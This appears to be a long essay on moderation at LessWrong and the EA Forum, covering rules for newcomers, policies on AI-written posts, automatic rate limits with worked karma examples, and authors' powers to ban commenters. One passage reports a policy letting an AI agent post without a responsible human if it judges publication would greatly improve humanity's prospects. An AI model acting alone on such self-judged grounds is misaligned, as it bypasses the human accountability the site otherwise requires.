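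The moderators disagreed about fiction from newcomers. One said he couldn't tell from a few paragraphs whether a story was any good and had no time to read to the end, so newcomers should first post something easier to judge. Bloom was sad about this but feared the moderator was right. The rule was meant to delay fiction until the team knew the writer. A user suggested that the site could at least recommend somewhere else to post it.

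### Text written by AI

By 2025 a growing number of posts and comments looked partly or wholly written by a language model. In March LessWrong adopted a policy that let people use AI as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value themselves, left out anything they hadn't checked or didn't understand, vouched for the result, and avoided the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. As a rough guideline, they were to spend at least one minute for every 50 words, enough to read the text several times and edit it substantially.

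Nobody can check how long a writer spent, so the guideline mostly helps honest people judge whether they have done enough. A moderator later thought it should also be more precise about how writers use the time, and was tempted to require them to spend it copy-editing.

Writers could still put AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open, or quote it when the AI's output was itself the subject. An AI agent, a system that can act online by itself, could post only with a human who had put real thought into the piece and would answer for it. But an agent with little-known information could post alone if it had good reason to believe that publishing would substantially improve humanity's prospects. One reader asked the team to extend this exception to information that would help animals or AIs.

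LessWrong's original policy on AI writing, from March 2025, did not distinguish between new and established users. The team later barred first-time writers from using any AI text. By August it was rejecting work that AI had generated, co-written or heavily assisted. In its notice on Deckard's *Why Scaling Creates “Out-of-Nowhere” Jumps* (2025), the team explained that new users had "inundated" the site with such work. Many of these posts reported conversations with chatbots that supposedly revealed something about the chatbots, or introduced a new concept to explain how chatbots work, often involving consciousness or recursion.

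Moderators have also used a category called "not obviously not Language Model", which puts the burden of proof on the newcomer, since they can reject a post when they are unsure that a person wrote it. One newcomer, whose first post compared processes inside AI models to human emotions, was told that the main problem was that the post resembled AI writing. The newcomer accepted the policy's aim but wanted the team to refine it.

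Some users asked why a good post should be unwelcome just because a machine wrote it. A moderator answered that people who can't write well usually can't judge writing well either, so the AI posts they choose to submit are much worse than the human ones. A commenter argued that when someone writes that a result surprised them, readers learn something about that person's thinking and can ask about it, but if a machine wrote the sentence, there may be nobody who was surprised.

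A non-native speaker objected that the rule would keep out good ideas from other cultures. This user had scored over 90 on TOEFL, a test of English, and used a language model to check grammar and technical terms. The ideas were their own, but they couldn't guarantee that the result wouldn't look like AI writing. A moderator regretted this, but said that judging each writer's reasons would take far too long, and that at worst non-native speakers would be no worse off than before these tools existed. Another non-native speaker disagreed with the first and asked them to stop speaking for everyone. The moderator's answer doesn't account for the fact that nobody rejected posts for sounding like a language model before these tools existed.

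The current policy dates from March 2026. LessWrong conceded that the earlier rule had amounted to a ban on AI writing, which the team enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. Authors must now put AI text in a block that names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. The definition covers more than text that a model wrote unaided:

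| Counts as AI text | Counts as the author's own |
|---|---|
| Text a model wrote | Text a person wrote and a model lightly edited |
| Text a person wrote and a model substantially revised | Text a person wrote using facts or arguments found with a model's help |
| Text a model wrote and a person revised | Computer code |

The software also scores each post for signs of AI writing and automatically rejects those that score too high. The team extended this check to established users and lowered the score that triggers rejection. Newcomers gained little from the new blocks, because the team still expects to reject most first posts that are largely AI text.

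Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, protested that the definition seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He dictates a draft, has a model tidy it to match his style and edits the result. Oliver Habryka, the head administrator, replied that he had not had dictation in mind and that light editing afterwards was fine. The moderators pointed out that all four posts Nanda had listed scored zero on their detector. Nanda also suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a piece as if they had written every word. The moderators refused, because they had seen too many people make that judgement badly, including some with high karma. An unknown writer who dictates a first post the same way is much less likely to get a direct answer from Habryka.

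The EA Forum is more permissive. It used to ask authors to disclose AI writing, but people who had barely used AI added needless warnings, while others claimed to have edited heavily when they hadn't. Under the rules that the EA Forum (2026) adopted in July, software called Pangram scans each post and, if its score is high enough, labels it partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Readers then decide whether to read it. Moderators may move a poor AI-written post off the main listing, and authors can contact them to dispute a label. The moderators say Pangram was remarkably accurate when they used it earlier, but give no error rate. The Forum explicitly allows non-native speakers to have a model correct their grammar.

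The permissive approach is harder on readers. Before these rules, one daily reader of the EA Forum complained that it got 15 to 20 posts a day, most with long, vague titles, and that most of the complicated posts by brand-new users turned out to be entirely AI-written. The reader said the titles alone made them want to leave.

### Two newcomers who gave up

One newcomer to LessWrong wrote essays arguing that capitalist competition makes it impossible to align AI and that human extinction will follow. After readers downvoted the essays, the writer announced that they would stop posting. They objected less to disagreement than to nobody explaining how the argument was wrong or useless, if it was.

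A commenter tried to explain the downvotes without defending them. They said that most LessWrong readers already believed something similar and couldn't abolish capitalism, and that the site's dislike of politics probably accounted for the rest. The commenter thought the essays were coherent and probably correct, but admitted not having read them properly because they had seen no reason to spend the time. Another user linked to a well-known essay by Scott Alexander on destructive competition and called the idea mainstream. The writer replied that Alexander describes the problem but never concludes that alignment is impossible.

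The writer took the commenter's admission as proof of the complaint that only popular members could count on being read, so a newcomer had no way in. This is partly right, since readers do use reputation to decide what to open. But the commenter's advice was also sound. The new claim was that alignment is impossible, where others say only that it is hard, and readers needed to see that claim before they dismissed the post as familiar.

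The second newcomer had an idea for a single metric to guide AI alignment and later described on the EA Forum how they had tried to publish it on LessWrong. According to the writer, moderators first called the post too simple, so the writer added detail. Moderators then called it too complex, so the writer cut it back. Finally, a moderator said they had a policy of not reading it in enough detail to decide, and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The team did not answer the writer's emails. The writer then raised the matter in an open thread and says they were banned for it.

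The writer believed that a simpler post on another subject might have unlocked the account, but did not want to write one just for that. They blamed gatekeeping and an echo chamber. On the EA Forum, though, one reader called the rejected post scattered and very hard to follow, and another skimmed it and found it confusing. The writer thanked the first reader for the honest feedback and agreed that the structure needed work.

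The moderators were probably right about the text, but they handled the writer badly if the account is accurate. We have only the writer's side of the ban. Two strangers explained in a sentence or two what the writer had apparently not understood from a long exchange. Neither newcomer's story shows whether the idea was any good, because nobody involved studied it closely enough to say.

### Which mistake happens more often

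The team does not seem to have published how many first submissions it receives or what share it rejects. The best figure comes from a moderator, who said in a comment on the 2025 policy that there were four or five AI-written posts a day, or roughly 1,500 to 1,800 a year if that rate held. Another moderator said that the team rejected AI-written work or warned its authors several times a day. Anyone can count the entries in the rejection log, but calculating a rejection rate also requires the number of first posts that moderators approved.

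The log supports the moderators' claim that a lot of what they stop is worthless. One user who looked through it found a Chinese article on an English-language site, a video message to Yudkowsky with no discernible point, and a post from someone who heard voices at night, and came away with more respect for the people who had to read all this. Others were less reassured. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member who studied the rejections to learn the rules was surprised by how many posts the moderators had turned away for suspected AI writing.

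These readers were describing impressions. The obvious rubbish also isn't evidence of how well moderators judge borderline cases, where they are most likely to be wrong. Bloom wrote that he had made mistakes, that others had caught some of them, and that he had to assume there were more. The log can't include people who read it and decided not to submit anything, or show what a rejected writer might have written later.

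AI-written posts that get past the moderators are also hard to count. A moderator said that readers complain when this happens. Another user asked how anyone could know about posts that fooled both the moderators and the readers. That user had published an AI-written piece as an experiment in March 2023, and it received some upvotes.

A strict filter is probably justified for most weak posts, because a bad post wastes a little of every reader's time and its author can send something better next week. The filter is hardest to defend when a submission is long, unusual or from an unfamiliar field, because moderators are least able to judge those posts in a few minutes. The team could find out how often it gets these wrong by mixing fifty randomly chosen rejected posts with fifty approved first posts and asking experienced users to rate them without knowing which were which.

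## Limiting how often people can post

Once the moderators have cleared a newcomer, that person can publish without waiting for review. For years, if someone then wrote a lot of mediocre comments, the team could only ban them or do nothing, and it usually did nothing. One moderator recalls a growing pile of users who seemed to need some intervention, but a ban felt too harsh, so the team would eventually give up and click "approve".

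In spring 2023 Raymond Arnold proposed making rate limits the main tool of moderation, arguing that moderators should use the least force needed to enforce a decision. A limit of one comment an hour on a single post could slow down a quarrel. A stricter limit could replace a permanent ban for someone who had ignored warnings, and would leave them a way to show they had changed. New users could start with a low limit and lose it once readers upvoted them.

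Arnold wasn't sure this would work, and said he might change his mind if most people would rather be banned than be second-class citizens. One commenter trusted bans more, arguing that everyone can see that a banned person is gone, while a limit quietly gives some ideas more room than others. By 2024, though, a moderator reported that limits caused much less bitterness than temporary bans and were far easier to reverse. People under a limit can still complain about it on the site, and many have.

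### How a limit works

When someone under a limit tries to comment, the software checks whether what they have written within the period has used up their allowance. A user limited to one comment a day who comments at noon on Monday can comment again at noon on Tuesday. LessWrong tells them this before they start writing. A user of GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site, complained that a comment over the limit vanished there, wasting the effort of writing it.

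An author or administrator can turn on a setting that lets people under a limit comment freely on a particular post. Most limits also let users comment freely on their own posts, but a few of the automatic ones do not. Users under any limit can still work on drafts.

Users can also edit old comments as often as they like. One user pointed out that people could get around a limit by adding replies to an existing comment, turning an argument into long comments that readers could only vote on as a whole. Arnold decided not to restrict edits unless people abused them.

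Arnold and Ruby Bloom disagreed about whether the limits should apply in discussions of moderation. Arnold was wary of restricting people in a debate that could affect their future ability to speak, and switched off the limits on most of his own moderation posts. Bloom replied that moderators mostly limit people who get in the way of productive conversation, and might want to keep them out of these discussions too. Banned users couldn't take part in them either.

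### The automatic system

At first, moderators set every limit by hand. When a fairly new user's last 20 comments averaged less than 1.5 karma, a moderator read them and limited the user to one comment a day if the comments weren't good enough. The average included authors' automatic upvotes of their own comments, so an average below 1 meant other readers had, on balance, downvoted the comments.

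In June 2023 Arnold announced software that sets limits without a moderator, in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*. The team was spending about 20 minutes a day reviewing new and downvoted users, and he found it tiring to keep deciding where the line was. He based the thresholds on the moderators' experience and spent about a month checking how the measures applied to existing users. The software uses four:

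- Total karma is the net score from all the votes a user has ever received.
- Recent karma is the net score of their last 20 posts and comments, however old, without their own upvotes.
- Last month's karma counts only those of the 20 that they published in the past 30 days.
- The number of separate downvoters is the number of different people who have downvoted their recent writing.

The last measure is there to stop one angry reader or a small clique from silencing someone. These are the thresholds as Arnold listed them in January 2025:

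| What triggers the limit | Separate downvoters needed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | None | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total karma of −1 or less | None | 1 comment a day, 1 post every 2 weeks |
| Recent karma of 1 or less, with total karma below 2,000 | None | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma of −1 or less | 3 | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma of −5 or less | 4 | 1 comment a day |
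| Recent karma of −15 or less, with total karma of 500 or less | 4 | 1 comment every 3 days |
| Last month's karma of −30 or less, with total karma of −1 or less | 5 | 1 comment a week |
| Recent karma of −15 or less | 4 | 1 post a week |
| Recent karma of −30 or less, with total karma of −1 or less | 5 | 1 post every 2 weeks |
| Recent karma of −45 or less, with total karma of −1 or less | 5 | 1 post every 3 weeks |
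| Recent karma of −60 or less, with total karma of −1 or less | 5 | 1 post every 4 weeks |
| Latest post at −15 or less | 4 | 1 post a week |
| Latest post at −45 or less | 5 | 1 post every 3 weeks |

A user can be under several limits at once. The limits in the first two rows and the hourly limit also cover comments on a user's own posts. Arnold compares the limit for negative total karma to a spam filter that sometimes catches a newcomer writing in good faith but lets them try again the next day. He exempted users with 2,000 karma from the three-a-day limit because he thought they were more likely to be having a long argument about something obscure than to be annoying people.

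The strictest comment limit is based on karma from the past month so that nobody gets stuck under it. Otherwise, someone allowed one comment a week would need many months to replace their bad comments with newer ones. If they get no more downvotes, they can try again under a lighter limit after about a month.

It is not entirely clear whom the other escalating limits cover. A later note in Arnold's post restricts them to users with negative total karma, because the team wanted them to apply only where a moderator would otherwise have considered a temporary ban. But in the list under the note, only some of the limits have that condition. The table uses the conditions given in the list.

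The January 2025 list is also probably not an exact guide to the rules in 2026. One user who had hit a limit complained that none of the published criteria seemed to fit and that the post was a year out of date. He then found the current rules on the site's moderation page. The rule that limited him allows three comments a day unless a user's last 20 posts and comments have a net score of at least 2. The older list has the same threshold, though the wording he quoted doesn't include an exemption for users with 2,000 karma.

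### One user's votes

Suppose the doctoral student has 300 karma, most of it from her essay on testing models for deception. She has written 20 comments since then, so the essay no longer counts towards her recent karma. Her last two comments were replies in an argument with a veteran who has 10,000 karma and a strong vote worth nine points.

| Comments | Written | Votes from other users | Points |
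|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over a month ago | None | 0 |
| 3 | Over a month ago | One upvote worth 2 on each | +6 |
| 2 | Over a month ago | One upvote worth 2 and one downvote worth 1 on each, the downvotes from two different readers | +2 |
| 3 | This month | None | 0 |
| 2 | This month | A strong downvote worth 9 on each, both from the veteran | −18 |

Her recent karma is 6 + 2 − 18 = −10, and last month's karma is −18. Three different people have downvoted her. Recent karma below 2 limits her to three comments a day, and a negative score with three downvoters means she must also wait an hour between them. Her score is also below −5, so a fourth downvoter would limit her to one comment a day. She can still publish posts freely.

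The scores could be exactly the same with a different number of downvoters:

| Who cast the downvotes | Separate downvoters | Her limit |
|---|---|---|
| One reader cast both ordinary downvotes, and the veteran cast both strong ones | 2 | 3 comments a day |
| As in the example | 3 | 3 comments a day, an hour apart |
| Two readers cast the ordinary downvotes, and two veterans cast the strong ones | 4 | 1 comment a day |

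Waiting doesn't help her, because recent karma covers her last 20 items, however old they are. If she writes 20 more comments and nobody votes on them, her recent karma will be zero and she will still be limited to three comments a day, so she needs upvotes.

### The power of one strong vote

The veteran took the student's recent karma from +8 to −10 with two votes. The other two downvoters had objected mildly, over a month earlier, to comments that ended up with positive scores, but they still counted towards the minimum. The user bhauth, whom the software had limited, described this weakness in a sarcastic list of tips for commenters. He advised people to strong-downvote a dumb comment on their post and not reply, because strong downvotes on a few replies can be enough to limit the commenter. Comments that get no votes also hurt the commenter, because they push older, upvoted ones out of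 the last 20.

Arnold agreed that counting separate downvoters didn't work well enough. People who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when most readers like what they write, so one strong vote can push them over the threshold. He suggested letting voters mark separately that a person should comment less, and counting only those marks. bhauth thought this would be annoying and that voters wouldn't read enough of someone's history to judge. He preferred to make strong votes count for less and look back over a fixed number of votes instead of 20 comments. He said that complaining got his limit lifted.

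Another user said he had waited seven days to post his objection, and believed that one person with enough karma could silence anyone. A moderator answered that a single downvote couldn't trigger a limit. According to the January 2025 list, that is true of the stricter limits, but the three-a-day limit has no minimum number of downvoters, so one strong downvote can trigger it for a user whose recent karma is low. Another moderator found that several people had downvoted the user, but thought the limit was far too harsh for a single exchange and promised to discuss the numbers with Arnold and Bloom.

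A critic who liked the system overall showed that a small difference in votes can lead to a much stricter limit. Someone whose comments usually earn two points, and who then writes two unpopular ones, may write one comment an hour if those two average about −19 but only one a day if they average about −21. The critic still expected few problems in practice, because LessWrong users downvote sparingly. The limits have made at least one user downvote less. That user called the thresholds far too low, compared four downvoters to a drive-by shooting with three friends, and said he now hesitated to strong-downvote anything but the worst crackpottery, trolling and spam.

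Upvotes from friends can also lift someone's limit. One user told a few people privately about his situation, and more than once somebody upvoted posts of his going back years. Arnold warned that this was probably voter fraud, which can lead to a ban. He didn't object to people upvoting a few recent comments they thought were unfairly downvoted.

The EA Forum adopted the same automatic limits in 2025. One user there proposed applying them only when about two-thirds of the votes on someone's writing were negative, and having a moderator check each case involving a user with moderate karma. Four of the nine votes on the student's comments were downvotes, so she would not have been limited under the first proposal.

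### Downvotes for unpopular views

Users also worry that people get limited for disagreeing, since readers downvote what they dislike. Arnold says he would be very concerned if this happened a lot, but he doesn't think it is usually why someone gets limited. In his experience, people who complain about it have mostly argued badly or repeated points the site has already discussed, while good criticism does very well. His examples are Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute, which was for a long time the most upvoted post on the site, and Paul Christiano's post on where he disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

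These examples are weak evidence about ordinary users, because both authors were already well known. Arnold's description of voting also supports part of the complaint. He thinks readers usually upvote poor comments that agree with the local consensus and downvote poor ones that disagree with it. The limits therefore mostly affect people who write poor dissenting comments, while people who write equally poor comments in agreement can keep posting. He accepts it is fair to ask whether readers should upvote those comments.

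The problem is harder when few readers can judge a claim. bhauth believed people had downvoted a correct technical statement of his because they didn't know the subject. Arnold had no good solution, because cranks also write technical-sounding comments and he thinks tolerating too many cranks drives away people doing real work. But he told bhauth that the system probably shouldn't have limited him.

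Even people who strongly distrust the moderators can accept limits based on votes. One defender of Said Achmiz did not object to limits for new users or for people with low recent karma. He objected only to the limit that moderators placed on Achmiz personally in 2023.

### Who is owed an explanation

The software shows people why it has limited them, but moderators who set limits by hand often gave little reason. In reply to *LW account restricted, OK for me but not sure about LessWrong*, a complaint from 2023, a moderator said the message its author had received was mostly a template. He explained that the team was spending a couple of person-hours a day reviewing content and couldn't read everyone's work thoroughly. He then looked at her writing more closely, found her comments mostly fine and removed the limit.

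In April 2024 Gerald Monroe, a frequent commenter on AI, started a thread about what he called a wave of bans. Moderators had limited how often more than a dozen people could post, apparently all for three weeks, and he went through their comments looking for a reason. He expected to find that the team was punishing people who doubted that AI would be catastrophic, but many of the people limited feared it would be. Several each had a good average score and one heavily downvoted comment. He thought almost all of them were genuinely trying to contribute.

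A moderator said the team was testing a new rule that flagged anyone who had received about five downvotes from users with over 1,000 karma on comments that already had negative scores. He and Habryka reviewed each case and limited how often about 60% of those flagged could post. The moderator didn't think the rule had an amazing record so far. He also said that people limited by hand saw no explanation when they tried to comment, and that the team probably should have built a way to show one.

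Habryka defended the decisions, saying he pays little attention to whether someone is trying because he judges how their comments affect the site's discussions. If he learned that a very good commenter wasn't trying, he would be more excited, since they might do even better with effort. He will also limit people whose comments do no obvious harm, to improve the ratio of useful writing to noise.

He thinks the team owes established users an explanation and a chance to change his mind, and admitted that it hadn't done enough of this. He thinks it mostly doesn't owe newcomers an explanation. "You do not by default have the right to be here," he wrote, adding that he couldn't justify his decisions to everyone he turned away. After many hundreds of hours of giving people individual feedback, he found that it rarely helped much, especially the second or third time. The exceptions were teenagers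 and people still learning English, whose writing does improve. He also said he holds himself to a higher standard before limiting people who disagree with him, and offered to tell anyone who was worried where they stood.

Monroe said moderators had punished him three times without a warning or an example he could learn from. Habryka quoted two private messages from April 2023. In one, a moderator told Monroe that most people didn't seem to find his comments helpful enough. In the other, Bloom criticized him for failing to reason in probabilities about Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. Bloom also noted that Monroe had earned under 1,000 karma from nearly 900 comments, and said the limit was his warning. The quotations convinced one sceptical reader. Monroe called the first message "astonishingly vague" and said Bloom's warning had come after the punishment.

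The team later limited Monroe again, to one comment and one post a week for three months. That time Arnold gave reasons in public, including two complaints from users outside the team. He mainly asked Monroe to try harder to understand other people and to stop making false claims about what they believed. But the team had not shown Monroe which comments it meant, so he couldn't check a claim about his comments as a whole.

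His earlier complaint was stronger. When moderators first limited him in 2023, he pointed out that he would have had more freedom with a new account. Arnold agreed that the team should have told him how and when the limit might end, and said that he expected new users to start with one comment a day too. The team eventually set the default for new users at three a day.

One person on Monroe's list apologized for a tasteless April Fools' joke that he assumed had caused his limit, and didn't contest the limit. Another said that hers followed an argument and lasted only a day. Monroe noticed that many others never wrote the 20 more comments needed for a single heavily downvoted one to stop counting toward their recent karma.

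## Letting authors control the comments on their posts

A rate limit applies to a user across the whole site, but many conflicts are between one author and one commenter. LessWrong lets authors handle these themselves by moderating the comments on their own posts. Authors have rarely used this power to ban anyone, but users were still arguing about it seven years after LessWrong introduced it.

### What authors can do

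Oliver Habryka announced the tools in 2018, in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*. An author first chooses a moderation style. "Easy Going" authors delete only obvious spam and trolling, "Norm Enforcing" authors try to uphold particular rules, and "Reign of Terror" authors delete anything they find annoying or counterproductive. Authors can also write their own guidelines, which people see when they start typing a comment. They can then:

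- delete a comment, with or without a public notice and a reason;
- delete a comment and all the replies to it without leaving a trace, with or without a private explanation;
- ban a user from commenting on one post;
- ban a user from commenting on any of their posts.

At launch, authors needed 100 karma to control the comments on their personal blog posts and 2,000 to do so on frontpage posts. The higher threshold was a compromise. The team thought the frontpage, as a public forum, should reflect the views of the whole community, but they also worried that promotion would feel like a punishment if authors lost control of the comments whenever a moderator promoted a post. Under these rules, an author with 300 karma could delete a rude comment from a personal post but not from a frontpage post, while an author with 10,000 karma could do both.

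One user found the higher threshold suspiciously convenient because it let Eliezer Yudkowsky delete comments from his promoted posts without a trace, but seemed to exclude most other frontpage authors. The user thought the team had built the feature to attract Yudkowsky's writing, and that this was probably the right decision, but objected to calling it a principle.

Habryka partly agreed. He said he already wanted authors to be able to moderate their personal posts before he discussed the new site with Yudkowsky, who hadn't asked for control over frontpage posts. But Yudkowsky was happy to cross-post his work only if he could delete comments, and Habryka called this a big consideration. Yudkowsky had also asked for a way to delete comments without a trace. Habryka saw another use for that, because one repeat offender had left over 100 comments on a single post and nobody wanted to scroll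 past 100 deletion notices.

Said Achmiz thought invisible deletion was the most dangerous part of the system and asked for a public log of every deletion and ban. He pointed out that Scott Alexander openly ran a "Reign of Terror" on his blog and still kept a public register of the people he banned. Another user feared that a log would help people evade bans and suggested delaying its entries. Habryka liked the idea, and the site now has a log.

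The log is a fairly weak check. A user who looked at it years later could see only ten deleted comments, and some bans he remembered were missing. The team had accidentally removed the buttons that load older entries and promised to restore them. Readers can check the log if they suspect an author of removing criticism, but most have no reason to suspect it.

### An archipelago of discussion rules

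The team hoped that authors would create different cultures on one site and that these would compete. Raymond Arnold developed the idea in 2018 under the name "Public Archipelago", which compares authors' comment sections to islands with their own customs. One author might want readers to attack every weak step in an argument, while another might want help with a half-formed idea.

Habryka still supported author control in 2025. The moderators had too little time to look after every post, and he thought that when nobody moderates a discussion, the people with the most time and stamina take it over. He expected commenters to benefit too, because they hate telling strangers to be reasonable without the authority to enforce it. He also said that author control let him ban fewer people from the whole site, though he eventually banned Achmiz anyway.

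Ben Pace said that moderators don't necessarily agree with the rules an author chooses. Some of his favourite comments on LessWrong lower the standing of the person they criticize, and many authors would rather not receive comments like that.

Achmiz thought the resulting system was baffling. Before commenting, he had to remember the site's rules, its vaguer norms and the author's stated policy, then guess how the author applied that policy in practice. One author's guidelines said he would delete anything he judged counterproductive, so Achmiz couldn't tell which comments would survive. He expected people to put less thought into comments that might be deleted on a whim. He believed the system worked only because most people ignored it and behaved as they would on any lightly moderated forum.

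That seems to be roughly what happened. Habryka said that ideally authors would ban users and delete comments much more, so that an archipelago would form. He had once cited the Alignment Forum as a good example of the idea, but by 2025 he considered its structure a pretty big mistake, for reasons he described as mostly separate from this dispute.

### Whether critics can simply write elsewhere

In mid-2025 Gordon Worley banned Achmiz from his posts after Achmiz criticized one about religion. Wei Dai then reopened the discussion under *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*. He argued that letting authors ban commenters relies too much on authors' rationality, because they have to judge their critics just when they are most likely to be biased. He didn't trust himself to judge his critics fairly, and had more or less committed to never banning anyone or deleting anything except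 obvious spam.

Habryka answered that a ban doesn't silence a critic, who can still write a post. Below each post, LessWrong automatically lists later posts that link to it, so readers of the original can find the reply. Habryka also thought that an author whose good writing had attracted nearly all of a post's readers should have some say over who else could address them. He didn't think readers had lost much if a banned critic couldn't find anyone willing to post a link to the critique.

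Pace was more worried about suppressing criticism, but he thought authors needed to be able to ban commenters for other reasons. He believed that one occasional commenter on the site had stolen money from another, and imagined how unpleasant it would be if the thief kept replying to the victim's posts. He also knew of bad romantic breakups and dishonest business dealings between users. An author might rather stop posting than explain such things to a moderator they had never met.

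Dai worried most about criticism too small to deserve its own post. Suppose a reader notices that the student's essay uses "deception" in two senses. The reader can point this out in a two-sentence comment, and the student can fix it that evening. Hardly anyone would write a whole post about it, and many people who had read the essay would never see such a post. Achmiz added that comments let people discuss several points at once and let bystanders easily step in when either side gets something wrong.

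Pace agreed that replying by post has many disadvantages. He also said that most of the site's substantial criticism had come in posts and quick takes, such as John Wentworth's attacks on other researchers' alignment strategies. Each is probably right about the kind of criticism they had in mind. A ban does little to stop someone from refuting an entire theory, but it can easily stop someone from correcting a definition.

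### How much bans deter

Pace guessed that authors had imposed between 30 and 100 bans in about seven years, counting each pair of author and commenter once. The site had about 4,000 logged-in users a week, and he thought the number of bans could grow tenfold without hindering most good critics. Habryka said he had seen almost no bans where he thought the two people would be better off talking.

Dai replied that if authors so rarely used the feature, it couldn't be doing much good either. He also suspected that the threat of a ban had already driven some critics away, which would make bans rare. Habryka was about 85% confident that bad commenters drive away more good critics than the threat of bans does. He based this on hundreds of interviews and conversations, including some with people who had chosen to write elsewhere.

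Achmiz said that Habryka couldn't possibly know this, because some of the people a ban policy discourages never post at all. His conclusion is too strong, since interviews can reach some of those people. But Habryka was giving his overall impression, and outsiders can't check how he weighed what people told him.

They also disagreed about whether votes could replace moderation by authors. Dai asked why the site should trust an author, who has an obvious conflict of interest, over readers, who mostly don't. Habryka replied that readers almost never downvote comments, and that most posts get fewer than ten comments, so there are few comments to sort by votes.

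The comment that led Worley to ban Achmiz was the top comment on his post, with 39 karma, and Dai thought this showed that readers valued it. Habryka guessed that most of the people who upvoted it had not read the post. Pace had marked his agreement after reading only the first few paragraphs, which fits this guess. He later read the whole post and still agreed with Achmiz's main point, but he thought the ban was fine because he found Achmiz's comments snide and often obtuse.

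### Muting instead of banning

Dai proposed that authors mute people instead. A muted person could still comment, and other readers would see the comment with a mark on it, but the author wouldn't see the comment unless they chose to. The same would apply to any replies. Achmiz noted that GreaterWrong already had a button for ignoring a user, which collapses that user's comments, and considered this better than a ban in nearly every way.

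Pace compared muting to a group conversation in which one person pretends not to hear another. Others would keep responding to the muted person and might conclude that the author had no answer. He preferred two separate conversations, with the banned critic writing their own post and discussing it there. Habryka thought authors would feel ashamed of the marks and avoid muting anyone. He also wanted everyone to see the same page, so that people would know what others had read.

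The team had considered a second comment section at the bottom of the page, where authors could move comments they didn't want to deal with, but every design felt awkward. Dai disliked the idea too, because few readers would scroll that far and a possibly biased author would still be deciding what they saw.

Dai suspected that authors who insisted on bans were protecting their status, or unconsciously wanted to make criticism harder to find, and that the team went along with this to keep them on the site. Muting gives an author who only wants to avoid reading someone's comments almost everything a ban would, so an author who still insists on a ban wants the comments off the page. The motive may be vanity, but there are other reasons to want this. Pace knew of someone who, he believed, went around the internet spreading falsehoods about another person, and muting would leave those falsehoods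 under the victim's posts for everyone else to read.

### When moderators would overrule an author

Habryka said he looked through the list of bans every week or so. He would ignore an isolated ban but would notice if an author banned an active commenter who often challenged the kind of thing that author wrote. After several such bans, he would probably ask the author why. If things went badly, the team could change the author's moderation powers or stop promoting their posts to the frontpage.

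Achmiz banned a newcomer he knew nothing about to see what would happen, and the software didn't ask him for a reason. He also pointed to bans that another user had apparently set by mistake without anyone noticing. Habryka's weekly check wasn't meant to catch cases like these.

Dai asked Pace how the team would respond to several kinds of abuse. Pace said that so far none of the bans had felt like abuse, and then worked through the cases:

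| What the author does | How Pace expected the team to respond |
|---|---|
| Deletes decisive criticism from several people and bans them all | Probably leave it alone, because the critics could publish their comments together and might earn more karma than the original post |
| Does the same to a lone critic, who then leaves the site | Perhaps take away the author's power to ban, thank the critic and encourage them to return |
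| Quietly enforces the rules more strictly against critics | Try to notice and counteract it, though some users might have to put up with extra annoyance |
| Bans everyone whose comments are "offensive" | Step in after about five bans, because so many good comments lower someone's status |
| Bans all the top 20 authors in the site's annual review | Probably reverse the bans |

Pace was thinking aloud about hypothetical cases, and he warned that the answers would depend on the circumstances. Dai thought that if the team really wanted authors to use these powers, it would have written down what authors could do and when moderators would reverse their decisions. The second case shows why written limits would help. A moderator can help the lone critic only after realizing that he has left and why, and could easily miss someone who quietly gives up after one deleted comment.

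### Complaining about a ban

Banned critics can still write on their own shortform, and some have used it to complain about the author who banned them. Pace said that authors should not routinely face retaliation for moderating their posts. He used "retaliation" to mean behaviour that predictably makes authors feel that banning anyone is illegitimate, or that a ban will hurt their reputation whatever their reasons.

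Pace described an author who finds a critic exhausting and bans him. The critic and his friends then call the author a coward on the critic's shortform, and other authors become afraid to ban anyone. Pace accepted that people could object to a particular ban if they made clear they didn't oppose all bans. He thought this was harder for the banned person, and compared loud complaints to making a scene whenever someone keeps their distance from you.

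Dai said he would first ask less biased people whether the author might have a good reason. If they couldn't think of one, he saw no reason to keep quiet about the suppression of useful criticism.

Zack M. Davis asked for an explicit rule, for instance that users could lose the right to complain about a particular author's ban but could still discuss the substance of that author's posts on their shortform. Pace didn't want to ban complaints outright, because some might be justified, and said he would sometimes have to judge by the results. This alarmed another user, who had banned Achmiz from his own posts and would have been glad to see him leave LessWrong. He warned that moderators who judge by results can pick the results they like, and that protecting authors from anything that made them feel bad about a ban would go much too far. Pace replied that he didn't support protecting authors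 to that extent.

Achmiz also asked whether an author's posts were private or public space. If they were private, a banned critic should be able to say what he liked on his own shortform, which was just as private. If they were public, authors shouldn't decide who could speak there. Letting authors ban people from a public space isn't quite a contradiction, because a café is open to the public and its owner can still turn someone away. But the owner has no say over what that person says elsewhere.

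Habryka's main defence of author bans was that critics could write elsewhere. That defence weakens as moderators police more of what critics write elsewhere. Davis's rule would limit the damage, since critics could still explain what was wrong with a post as long as they didn't attack the author for banning them. But the rule would also stop critics from telling readers why their objections weren't under the original post, which some readers would reasonably want to know.

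### Posts that set rules for everyone

Author bans cause a different problem when a post is about how everyone should behave. Duncan Sabien had barred Davis from commenting on his posts before publishing *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*. In April 2023, users considered making a similar list official while Achmiz and others still couldn't comment on Sabien's post. One reader thought this had helped start the open conflict between Sabien and Achmiz that spring.

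Davis could answer in a post of his own, but he was an experienced essayist who already had readers. A newer user would have found it much harder to get people to read a reply.

Someone who can't comment on a post can usually ignore it. If Worley is wrong about religion, Achmiz loses little by not saying so under Worley's post. But if the site adopts an author's rules, they apply to the people the author has barred, who probably include those who disagree with the rules most. An author who presents a list as the basics and blocks opponents also makes the list look more widely accepted than it is, because some of its strongest critics are missing from the comments.

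Arnold proposed that posts meant to set norms for the site should be open to comments from everyone. This would fix the worst of the problem, but moderators would have to decide which posts qualify. An author may not know when publishing a post that others will want to turn it into a rule, as happened with the lists by Sabien and Rob Bensinger.

The proposal would also force some authors to choose between writing about norms and avoiding a person they can't stand. Moderators could prevent this by opening their own thread as soon as anyone suggests adopting a list of norms. The author could keep the ban on the original post, and everyone the norms would affect could argue about them in the new thread.

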